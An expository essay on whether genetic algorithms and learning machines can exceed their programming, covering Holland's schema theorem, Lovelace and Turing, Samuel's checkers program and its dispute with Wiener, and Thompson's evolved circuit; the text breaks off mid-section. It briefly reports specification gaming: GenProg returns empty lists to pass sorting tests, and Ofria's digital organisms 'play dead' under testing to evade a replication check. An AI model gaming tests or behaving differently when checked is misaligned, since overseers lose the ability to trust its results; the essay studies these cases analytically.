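# Can a genetic algorithm become more than the sum of its programming? The debate over open-ended improvement in machines

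## What is a genetic algorithm, and what would it mean to exceed its programming?

A genetic algorithm is a computer program that searches for a good solution to a problem by imitating evolution. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of rounds. The method is modeled on Darwin's theory of natural selection and takes its vocabulary from genetics. Engineers have used it to design turbines, lay out circuits and schedule factory work. Biologists have used it to study evolution, and economists have used it to study markets.

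People write every line of a genetic algorithm, yet its results still surprise them, which is partly why they still argue about whether it can exceed its programming. Sceptics since Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could originate nothing, have held that a machine produces only what its author put into it. Others point to evolved designs that nobody foresaw, such as electronic circuits from the 1990s that their makers could not fully explain, and some expect that artificial evolution could keep producing new inventions indefinitely. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "more than its programming" has at least five meanings and people disagree about what counts as the programming.

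### How the algorithm works

The designer begins with an encoding, a way of writing any candidate solution as a string of symbols, usually ones and zeros. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gives the example of a robot that must find its way from an entrance to an exit. Two digits stand for each move (10 for forward, 01 for left, and so on), so a route of 100 moves becomes a string of 200 digits. This string is the candidate's genotype, which the program copies and varies. The search space is the set of all strings that the encoding can express.

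The designer also writes a fitness function, the rule that scores each candidate. The closer the robot ends up to the exit, the higher its score. The program then runs a loop.

1. Fill the population with random strings.
2. Score every string with the fitness function.
3. Draw pairs of parents at random, with odds that favour high scores. The same string can become a parent several times.
4. With a set probability, cross each pair over: cut both strings at the same random point and swap the tails. Otherwise copy the parents as they are.
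5. Mutate the offspring by flipping each digit with a small probability.
6. Replace the old population with the offspring and return to step 2.

Each pass is called a generation, and Mitchell says a typical run lasts 50 to 500 or more generations. Fogel (1994), in *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization*, puts the usual probability of crossover between 0.6 and 0.95 and that of mutation between 0.001 and 0.01 per digit. Designers vary nearly every step. Some pick parents through small tournaments, some rank the strings and ignore the size of the gaps between scores, and some cut the strings in two places during crossover.

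### One generation by hand

A toy case from Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) is small enough to follow on paper. The strings have eight digits, the population has four members, and the score is simply the number of ones. The probability of crossover is 0.7 and that of mutation 0.001. Suppose the random start gives these four strings:

| Name | String | Score | Chance at each draw |
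|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 17% |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 50% |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 8% |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 25% |

The scores add up to 12, an average of 3. The last column shows each string's chance of being picked on each draw, which equals its share of the total score, like a slice of a roulette wheel. Four spins might pick B and D as the first pair of parents and B and C as the second. A is not picked, so it leaves no offspring. B and D cross over after the first digit. B and C do not cross over, so the program copies them whole. Then mutation flips two digits.

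| Parents | Offspring before mutation | Offspring after mutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 10110100 | 10110000 | 3 |
| B and D | 01101110 | 01101110 | 5 |
| B and C (copy of B) | 11101110 | 01101110 | 5 |
| B and C (copy of C) | 00100000 | 00100000 | 1 |

The total has risen from 12 to 14 and the average from 3 to 3.5, but the best string, which scored 6, is gone. Selection raised the total from 12 to 16, because B went in twice and A dropped out. Crossover left the total unchanged, since swapping tails only moves ones from string to string. Mutation then lowered it to 14 by flipping two ones to zeros. Two flips in one generation would be rare at this setting, happening in roughly one generation in 2,000.

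Mutation is still necessary. All four of the original strings end in 0, and crossing cannot put a 1 in a position where no parent has one. Without mutation, the population could reach 11111110 but never 11111111. Mitchell notes that with mutation, repeating the process eventually produces the string of all ones. Fogel ran the same problem with 100 digits and 100 parents. There were more than 10^30 possible strings, and the population converged rapidly on all ones.

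Counting ones is easy because every step towards the goal raises the score, but most problems are harder. The standard way to picture them is the fitness landscape, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1931. Every genotype is a place on a map, its score is the height of the ground, and small changes lead to neighbouring places. A population tends to climb, but it can end up on a minor hill from which every small step leads down. Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *The Basics*, a chapter of their textbook on evolving neural networks, tried several evolutionary methods on a test function with 100 variables and many such hills. None reached the highest point, and the simple genetic algorithm was among those that fell behind.

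### Holland, his forerunners and genetic programming

Credit for the method usually goes to John Holland, who developed it with students and colleagues at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s and described it in his 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Holland wanted to understand adaptation in general more than to solve particular problems. *A Quick Presentation of Evolutionary Computation* counts about ten independent beginnings of the field from 1953 onward, and Fogel lists Alex Fraser, Hans Bremermann and a group around Reed alongside Holland as people who proposed similar algorithms. In his 1992 *Scientific American* article, *Genetic Algorithms*, Holland recalled that the first attempts fared poorly because they relied on mutation and neglected mating. This is somewhat unfair to Fraser, who was already crossing binary strings in 1957, though to simulate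 genetics rather than solve engineering problems.

What Holland did add was a theory of why crossing strings should help. Take a pattern such as 11\*\*\*\*\*\*, where an asterisk matches either digit. Holland called such a pattern a schema. Every string that the program scores is also a sample of every schema it fits, so a few thousand strings test a vastly larger number of patterns at the same time. His schema theorem puts a lower bound on how many strings should fit a given schema s in the next generation:

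E[N(s, t+1)] ≥ N(s, t) × û(s, t)/F̄(t) × [1 − p_c × d/(L − 1)] × (1 − p_m)^o

N is the number of strings that fit the schema, û their average score, and F̄ the average score of the whole population. The two bracketed terms allow for crossover and mutation breaking the schema. In them, p_c and p_m are the probabilities of crossover and mutation, L is the length of the strings, d the distance between the schema's outermost fixed digits, and o the number of fixed digits. In the worked example, only B fits 11\*\*\*\*\*\*. It scores twice the average, so the bound is 2 × 0.9 × 0.998, or about 1.8 strings. The actual next generation has none, because the cut after the first digit split the schema in one mating and a mutation broke it in the other. The theorem concerns expected numbers, and in a population of four, chance can move the actual number far from the expected one. Over many strings and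 generations, short schemas that stay above average should multiply, and Holland supposed that crossover then combines them into better and better strings. Mitchell calls this the building-block hypothesis and warns that the usual reading of the theorem rests on assumptions that may fail for real genetic algorithms.

If the hypothesis is right, it explains how the loop could produce a good string that nobody supplied and that was not in the first population. It leaves open how much credit belongs to the person who chose the encoding, since the encoding determines which patterns are short.

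Holland also saw why computer programs are hard to breed: mating or mutating the text of a FORTRAN program usually produces something that is not a program. Genetic programming, which John Koza established around 1990, avoids this problem by writing each program as a tree of operations and variables and swapping whole branches between parents. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, illustrates the difference between trees and bit strings with two identical copies of the formula for the bell curve. Moving a branch of one copy to a different place on the other produces a new formula, but two identical bit strings cut at the same point can only reproduce themselves. Trees can also grow because they have no set size, whereas an eight-bit encoding is limited to 256 strings.

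### Where the programming ends

In the toy example, a person fixed the encoding, the fitness function, the operators (selection, crossover and mutation) and their probabilities. The person did not choose the random numbers that determined which strings were paired and which digits flipped. Mitchell notes that two runs with different random seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator, will generally differ in detail. Larger applications also take in data, such as test cases or measurements, and all of them run on a physical machine.

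Altenberg observes that in evolutionary algorithms, the code for the fitness function and the operators is separate from the data structures that hold the candidates, and all of it is separate from the operating system and the hardware. In an organism these layers are enmeshed, because the molecules that copy and mutate a genome are themselves products of that genome. It is therefore possible to draw a line around a genetic algorithm's programming, but there are several places to draw it, and whether the algorithm can exceed its programming depends on which one is chosen.

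If "programming" means only the algorithm's loop, almost every useful result exceeds it. Toffoli (1999), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, calls the loop the driver and points out that it works without any reference to what the strings mean; only the fitness function supplies an interpretation. The driver that maximises ones will also evolve turbines, though it contains nothing about them. This definition makes the believer's case too easy. A broader definition covers everything that goes into the run, including the seed, the data and the machine. Most computers generate random numbers with a fixed formula, so the same program with the same seed and data produces the same populations every time. This definition makes the sceptic's case just as easy, because no result can exceed programming that is defined to include all of its causes.

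The question is clearer if the programming is distinguished from its inputs. Here, the programming means the instructions, the encoding and the fitness function, all of which the designer writes. Random numbers, data and the physical surroundings count as inputs. The question is then whether the output goes beyond what the designer wrote, and what the inputs contributed.

In some cases, it is still unclear what counts as programming and what counts as data. The political scientist Robert Axelrod bred strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the cooperator gets none. Axelrod encoded each strategy as a string of 70 digits, which allows about 10^21 strategies, and each run tested only 1,000. A strategy's fitness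 was its average score against eight fixed strategies that people had submitted to an earlier tournament. According to Mitchell, most of the evolved strategies resembled the tournament's winner, TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Some scored substantially higher because they exploited weaknesses in several of the eight. Axelrod had not written those weaknesses, so they look like data. But he had chosen the eight opponents and built them into the fitness function, so a sceptic can fairly call the weaknesses part of the programming.

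In a second experiment, Axelrod dropped the eight opponents he had supplied and had the population play against itself. He still supplied the game, and the scoring rule stayed the same, but the strings that scored best changed as their opponents changed. Uncooperative strategies did best at first. After 10 to 20 generations, strategies that returned cooperation and punished defection began to take over.

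What a designer writes can also differ from what the designer means. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by genetic programming and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. This solution satisfied the fitness function as written, but not the one the researchers had in mind. People who disagree about whether the result went beyond the programming may still agree on every fact of the case.

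### Five readings of "more than its programming"

The least demanding reading is *unforeseen results*, in which the program produces something its designer did not expect. When the computer artist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over the ground in 1994, he hoped for clever limbs but got tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they acknowledge that it is subjective to the experimenter. This reading therefore depends partly on the observer, since a designer with more foresight would have been surprised less often. Their 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, show that such surprises happen but not how often, because the organisers had asked for surprising stories.

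*Better performance than the designer's* can be measured. Holland reports a jet-turbine project with at least 100 variables and more than 10^387 possible designs. An engineer working alone took about eight weeks to reach a satisfactory design. With an expert system, a program of hand-written rules, an engineer got twice the improvement in less than a day, and with a genetic algorithm, three times the improvement in two days. However, the engineer seeded the genetic algorithm with the expert system's designs, so the two results are not independent. Mitchell cautions that Axelrod's high scorers had specialised in beating eight particular opponents and might do worse than TIT FOR TAT against others, a concern that applies widely.

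A stronger claim, *added information*, is that the finished genotype holds knowledge the designer did not put there. Fogel describes the genotype as a store of "historically acquired information", and Axelrod's winning strings are an example because they had come to reflect their opponents' weaknesses. Toffoli gives the sceptic's side, using the example of evolving a camera. He argues that although the fitness function need only specify what a camera does in theory, in practice the designer must also reward the right intermediate steps in the right order, and so must already know what a camera might look like and how to make one. The knowledge in the final design would then have come from the designer, through the fitness function.

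People who worry about runaway machines, or hope for living ones, often take exceeding its programming to mean that a program develops aims of its own. The best-known apparent case comes from Charles Ofria's work with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete to spread. To stop mutations from speeding up replication, Ofria tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating in response to the test environment's unchanging inputs, in effect "playing dead", and they resumed in the main population. Selection is enough to explain this apparent defiance without supposing that any organism wanted anything, because mutants that stopped during the test survived it and those that did not stop were deleted.

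The last reading, *unending novelty*, concerns the process rather than any single product. Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and often more complex things with no evident limit. Life on Earth is the usual example. A simulated example would be a world where new kinds of organism kept appearing for as long as it ran. The ones-counting program doesn't qualify because it has only 256 possible strings. Axelrod's 70-digit encoding is also finite, but no run could exhaust it, so its size need not be the limit that matters in practice. Toffoli attributes the practical limit to the fixed fitness function. He argues that evolution in nature is fastest when organisms change the conditions of their own success, as when tall trees shade their neighbours and the whole forest has to grow taller.

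A system can exceed its programming in one of these senses but not in another. A pocket calculator is better than its designer at long division but surprises nobody. A program that crashes may surprise its author without doing anything better than the author could. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on never repeats itself, yet anyone can predict its output. A device that records radio static takes in information that no designer wrote, but it gains no skill. Natural evolution has produced more novelty than any computer and, as Lehman and colleagues say, has done so without foresight or intention. A guard dog that leaves its post to chase a cat has an aim that its trainer did not give it, but it has not invented anything.

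The same is true of genetic algorithms. Sims's toppling creatures were unforeseen, but nobody would consider toppling an improvement on walking. The turbine program outperformed the engineer at the engineer's goal, which isn't evidence that it had a goal of its own. A believer who cites a surprising design as evidence of endless invention is therefore confusing two senses of exceeding a program, as is a sceptic who dismisses the design because the program had no goal of its own. The eight-digit program doesn't exceed its programming in any sense, because its designer knows the answer in advance and could type it in. Yet it runs essentially the same loop as the turbine program, so the difference between them must lie in the encoding, the fitness function and the inputs.

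## Can a machine originate anything?

Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a machine of wheels and punched cards, could originate nothing. This was more than a century before anyone ran a genetic algorithm on a computer. But if her argument is sound, it applies to every machine that follows instructions, including genetic algorithms, however clever their encoding or fitness function.

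### What Lovelace claimed about the Analytical Engine

Babbage planned the Engine as a general-purpose mechanical calculator but never completed it. Lovelace described it in a series of lettered notes. The famous remark comes near the start of Note G, where she warns readers against exaggerating the machine's powers. The Engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new relations or truths. It was meant to help people use "what we are already acquainted with".

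Her examples show that the Engine could tell people things they didn't already know, despite how that last phrase sounds. In Note F she points out that it could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, provided the series of operations was known. Her example is the moon's motion, for which astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients. Only 101 agreed exactly between calculations, and 14 differed in sign. She expected the Engine to remove errors of calculation, and nobody could have said in advance which figures would turn out right. In Note G she sets out how the Engine would compute the Bernoulli numbers, an endless sequence in which each number depends on those before it. Twenty-five operation cards are enough to compute as many as anyone wants, so most of the output would be new to the person who prepared the cards.

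Lovelace therefore required the programmer to know the method, but not the results. This position is stronger than the one people usually attack, and it describes most computing well, but genetic algorithms are an awkward case. An engineer who evolves a turbine knows how to order the computer to run the search, and in that sense the turbine is something we know how to order. But the engineer does not know how to get from the requirements to that particular design, or there would be no need to search. Lovelace had no reason to separate these two kinds of knowledge, because in her examples whoever ordered the calculation also knew why each step led to the answer.

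### Turing's reply about surprise

The mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), treated Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He took the quotation from Douglas Hartree, who had added that the remark did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself". Turing agreed, and thought Lovelace had lacked evidence that machines could do this.

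Turing also made an argument that he suspected had not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves in definite steps from state to state, and the Analytical Engine was a universal computer of this kind. If any such machine can originate something, the Engine could have too, given the right program. The limit Lovelace described therefore cannot come from the hardware and would have to hold for every possible program.

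Turing then answered two other versions of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. The second, which he thought was better, was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, which he attributed to calculating in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". He would assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result. He expected critics to say that such surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and did the machine no credit. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

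More importantly, Turing attributes the belief that machines cannot surprise us to the assumption that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He calls this a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, and says it leads them to see no virtue in merely working out consequences.

### Does surprise show originality?

The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix objected in 2021 that Turing had replaced Lovelace's question, whether a machine can originate anything, with the question of whether it can surprise us. Lovelace's notes never mention surprise, and originality is neither necessary nor sufficient for surprise. A rainbow can surprise someone although nobody has been original, and a friend's original theorem may come as no surprise. Delacroix also distinguishes trivial surprises, which arise because people can store and process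 only so much information, from those that make people rethink their understanding of something. Turing's surprise at voltages he had wrongly assumed to be equal is of the trivial kind.

She is right about this, and Turing's paper contains a better example than the voltages. In answering a different objection, Turing describes a small program that he had set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones. The program could surprise its audience every time, but nobody would call it original. A year later, in his BBC talk *Can digital computers think?*, Turing (1951) set a slightly stricter standard. If a program led to something interesting that people had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated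 it. The number scrambler fails this standard because its replies are not interesting, but Turing did not say what would count as interesting. The Lovelace Test, which other researchers proposed in 2001, also depends on what a machine's designer can account for.

Delacroix argues that to originate something is to challenge expectations that other people share while remaining intelligible to them, and that the result must have some future beyond its first appearance. She applies this to AlphaGo, the program whose 37th move in a 2016 game of Go had not occurred to any expert. She says that the move was one of the many that the rules allow, and that the experts, rather than AlphaGo, originated something when they saw that it overturned their ideas of strategy.

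Delacroix's argument that AlphaGo originated nothing is less convincing. A human champion's new move is also one of the many that the rules allow, so that fact cannot show that the program originated nothing. The remaining difference is the effort to interpret other people's expectations, which AlphaGo certainly did not make. But natural evolution makes no such effort either, so by this standard it did not originate the eye or the wing. Someone may accept that use of the word, but it then no longer helps answer whether a blind process can produce designs that nobody supplied, or designs better than anyone could have supplied. Delacroix's objection shows that surprise is not evidence of originality, but it does not show that machines cannot produce either kind of design.

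### Turing's child machine

Turing's second reply began as a way to save labour. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in typed conversation. Sixty people working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day would need fifty years to write the program, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He proposed instead writing a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then educating it.

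Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, try to teach it, then try another and see whether it did better. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an intelligent experimenter can measure advantages more quickly than natural selection can and need not rely on random mutations. An experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will improve it.

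Turing's proposal is close to a genetic algorithm with a person as the fitness function, though he mentions neither a population nor crossover. He also wanted randomness in the learning itself, which he regarded as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, which is 81. A searcher can try 51, 52, 53 and onwards, or pick numbers at random until one works. Picking at random requires no record of the numbers already tried, and Turing noted that such a record would hardly be possible for every genetic combination in evolution.

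The experimenter contributes a lot here, by judging every machine and perhaps choosing the mutations too. But Turing also identified a limit on part of that contribution. If a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the pupil cannot receive more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A thousand yes-or-no verdicts therefore carry at most a thousand bits. If the pupil ends up with more information than that, the rest must have come from its original design, chance or its other experience.

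It seems puzzling that a machine that follows fixed rules can learn. Turing's solution was that the machine's rules of operation never change, and learning changes only other rules, which are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and hold only for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws are passed and repealed under it. In a genetic algorithm, the loop and the fitness function usually stay the same throughout a run while the genotypes change.

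Turing's reply addresses Lovelace's actual claim because it concerns how a machine arrives at its procedure. In ordinary computing, he says, the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, even if the teacher can predict its behaviour to some extent. If nobody knows what procedure the machine has learned, it is odd to say that it does only what we know how to order it to do. By 1950, though, Turing had taught only one simple child machine a few things, by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

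### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who worked on machine learning in his spare time, described a program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that learned to play the game well enough for good amateurs to call it "tricky but beatable". Checkers suited him because its rules are simple but no known procedure guaranteed a win or a draw. He estimated that exploring every line of play would involve 10^40 choices of move and take 10^21 centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

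The program looked ahead at least three moves, and further when pieces were about to change hands. It gave each position at the end of a line of play a score, then worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the move that was best for itself and its opponent the move that was worst for it. The score was a weighted sum:

score = c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + cₙtₙ

Each term t compares the two sides on one feature of the position, and its coefficient c determines how much that feature counts. Samuel tried two ways to improve the program's play.

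One of Samuel's methods was rote learning, in which the program stored positions from its games along with their scores. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score was itself based on looking three moves further, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. The program then stored the new score, which could extend the look-ahead again in a later game. After saving about 53,000 positions, it played a very good opening and recognised most winning and losing endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He also had to give it what he called a sense of direction by slightly reducing a position's score for each move it lay in the future. Without this, a program with a won game could not distinguish a quick win from aimless moves that kept the win available.

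The other method, the one that matters for the dispute, changed the scoring itself. The program used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38. It played as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its scoring after every move, while Beta kept its scoring fixed for the whole game.

1. Alpha compares the score it gave its position one move earlier with the score it now gets by looking ahead. Call the difference delta. A positive delta means that Alpha had undervalued its position.
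2. For each term, Alpha checks whether the term's contribution to the earlier score had the same sign as delta, and updates a running correlation: C_new = C_old + (s − C_old)/N. Here s is 1 if the signs match and −1 if they do not, and N grows with use from 16 to at most 256. One match moves a new term from 0 to only 1/16.
3. The term with the strongest correlation gets the largest coefficient and the others get smaller ones in proportion. If a correlation turns negative, the term changes sign.
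4. The term with the weakest correlation gets a mark against it. After eight marks it goes to the bottom of a reserve list, and the term at the top of that list takes its place.

Samuel's program had two players, Alpha and Beta. If Alpha won the game, Beta took over its scoring method. If Alpha lost three times, the program set the leading coefficient in Alpha's scoring to zero, on the assumption that its changes were going in the wrong direction. Samuel described learning as a search for the highest point in a space with many lesser peaks, where the program could get trapped, as a genetic algorithm can. Like a genetic algorithm, his program kept whichever version did better. It was not one itself, because it had two players instead of a population and calculated its changes from its errors instead of making them at random.

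In a first series of 28 games, Samuel's checkers program discarded and replaced 29 different terms, and at least 20 different terms held the largest coefficient at some point. It developed a good middle game, but its openings and endings stayed weak. Samuel reported that a computer could learn to beat the person who wrote its program in 8 or 10 hours of play. This was a real achievement, but people overestimated it. Samuel acknowledged in his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the improved program still could not outplay checkers masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the work created a false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

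Samuel had supplied the rules, the list of terms and the learning procedure, but not the selection of terms, their weights or even their signs, which he did not know. Ignoring weights, there are about 22 billion ways to pick 16 terms from 38. He did fix the sign of one term, so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. If he had reversed that sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at losing.

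### The dispute in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture published in *Science* in May 1960, Norbert Wiener attacked the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisms and machines), argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. His main evidence was IBM's work on checkers. After 10 to 20 hours, he wrote, learning machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. He granted that they considered a fixed set of factors, but said they showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted those factors, and that their maker no longer had fully effective control over them.

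Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand the elements of any machine's behaviour, but he worried that they might do so too late, because a machine can act much faster than its makers can work out what it is doing. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival, if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted.

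Samuel replied in the same journal that September. His central statement, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, is that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and does not work by magic, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, coverage of Wiener's warnings presented him as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind.

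Samuel and Wiener agreed about what the program had done, and Samuel had already reported in his own paper that it could beat him. They were arguing partly about different things. Samuel denied that machines have a will, but Wiener's examples of the bottle factory and the war game don't depend on one. Both go wrong because the machine pursues the purpose someone gave it. Wiener did invite Samuel's reply, though, by writing about the "real tactical intentions" of a machine's operations and comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. Both descriptions suggest that machines have purposes of their own.

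Samuel did not change his mind. Two years later, in the abstract of his survey *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) reviewed a 1952 paper by Wiener and accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He preferred Wiener's earlier view that machines endanger people by embodying their makers' stupidities and shortcomings, not through any independent will. The bottle factory example fits that earlier view fairly well.

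### Does "derived from" mean "no more than"?

Samuel's argument can be set out in four statements.

1. Unless it malfunctions, a machine does only what its instructions specify.
2. A human programmer supplies the instructions.
3. Any intention that the machine seems to have is therefore either one that the programmer specified or one derived from these by the programmer's rules.
4. So nothing comes out of the machine that the programmer did not put in.

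The first statement needs a small amendment, because a machine's behaviour also depends on its inputs. When Alpha played against people, their moves, which Samuel did not choose, affected what it learned. But this does not fully answer Samuel, since the program also learned by playing against itself.

The problem is the step from the third statement to the fourth, which depends on what "put in" means. If it means that the output follows from the instructions and the inputs, the fourth statement is true but not very informative. The theorems of geometry follow from Euclid's axioms, and nobody infers that Euclid knew them all or that later geometers discovered nothing. If "put in" means that the programmer knew or chose the output, the statement is false. Samuel's own paper described the correct signs and weights of his terms as "unknown and unspecified", so he could not have put them in. The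 conclusion seems both true and important only if one switches from one meaning to the other, which is the fallacy that Turing had described ten years earlier.

A defender of Samuel can point out that the program could weigh only the terms, or features, that he had thought to include. Samuel accepted the criticism that it should generate terms for itself, but said that nobody had devised a satisfactory way to do this. He had also been unable to define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use, so the program had to do without them. This seriously limited what it could originate, but the limit came from the encoding of one program, not from the general fact that the program's behaviour derived from instructions. A machine that built its own terms would also be following instructions, and that alone is no reason why it could not find a feature that no checkers player had ever noticed.

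The argument is much stronger about aims, which is what Samuel was discussing. His program learned which features of a position were worth pursuing, and he described the lesser terms as intermediate goals. But it gave those features weight because they helped it win, and no amount of learning could have made it play to lose while the sign of the piece term stayed fixed. Neither Wiener's evidence nor the turbine program's success shows otherwise.

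Derived aims are not necessarily safe, or what the programmer would have wanted. Charles Ofria's digital organisms stopped replicating whenever he tested them. Their behaviour derived entirely from mutation and from rules he had written, yet it defeated the purpose for which he had written them. Aims can therefore derive from the programmer's intentions without agreeing with them, and Wiener's warning depends only on that difference.

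### Genes, schooling and the will

If following from something earlier rules out originality, people cannot be original either. People don't choose their genes, and others provide their early schooling. Their later choices, including what to learn next, depend on how these have shaped them. Replacing "instructions" with "genes and upbringing" in Samuel's argument leads to the conclusion that nothing comes out of a person that was not put in.

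Samuel anticipated this objection. In the passage that Today in Science History quotes, he wrote that anyone who disagrees with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He evidently considered both options absurd. His answer is therefore that the argument does not apply to people because, unlike machines, they have a will that is not mechanical.

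This makes the whole case depend on a claim about human beings that he does not support in that passage. It also leaves out the view, held by many philosophers, that people's actions have mechanical causes and their will is still real. On that view, an intention can be one's own even if it derives from something earlier. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later argued that human intentions derive from natural selection. Someone who accepts this may still think that Samuel's checkers program had no will, but needs a different reason, such as how simple the program was or how little it could revise.

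Samuel could have pointed to a better difference between people and machines. A program's apparent purposes can belong to its author, who had purposes of their own. Natural selection intended nothing, so a person's aims can belong only to that person. Parents and teachers do have intentions for children, but they do not write the child from scratch. This difference is a reasonable ground for crediting the aims of a hand-written program to the programmer. It is a weaker ground when a program has gone through thousands of rounds of variation and selection, because the author chose the test but never saw most of the candidates. It also settles only who owns the aims. Finding out whether the resulting design contains knowledge its author lacked requires examining the design.

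## Have evolved designs gone beyond what their designers knew?

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to design an electronic circuit on a real chip, then tried to find out how the circuit worked. It is a good test of whether an evolved design can contain knowledge its designer lacked, because Thompson described in detail what he had given the algorithm.

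### Thompson's tone circuit

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading bits into the chip's memory. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Eighteen bits determined what each cell computed and how it passed signals to its four neighbours, so a genotype for all 100 cells had 1,800 bits, giving about 10^542 possible genotypes. No setting could damage the chip, so the algorithm could test any of them.

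The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kHz (a thousand cycles per second) from one of 10 kHz by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by timing each cycle, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and would take about 500 nanoseconds to pass through all 100 cells, while a single cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. Thompson reports that many people thought the task was impossible.

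The genetic algorithm was an ordinary one. It started with 50 random strings and always kept the best. It bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with a crossover probability of 0.7 and an average of 2.7 mutations per string. To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage:

score ∝ |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|

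S₁ is the total output during the 1 kHz tones, S₁₀ is the total during the 10 kHz tones, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that differ by less than 1%. Only the size of the difference between the two totals mattered, so a circuit could use the high voltage for either tone.

No circuit in the first population could tell the two tones apart, and the best one put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,100 it held a nearly steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone but still copied its input for the other tone. At generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with odd waveforms in between. The high and low voltages had swapped tones by generation 2,800, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. The experiment ran for two to three weeks while Thompson worked on another project, and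 nearly all of that time went on the five-second tests.

### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson then looked for the parts the circuit needed to function. He traced every path of wires that led to the output and removed everything else, which left about half of the circuit. Next, a program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the clamp in place. It then tried another cell. Some clamps caused only rare spikes that the automatic test missed, so Thompson also watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. He found 32 cells that could not be clamped without hurting performance.

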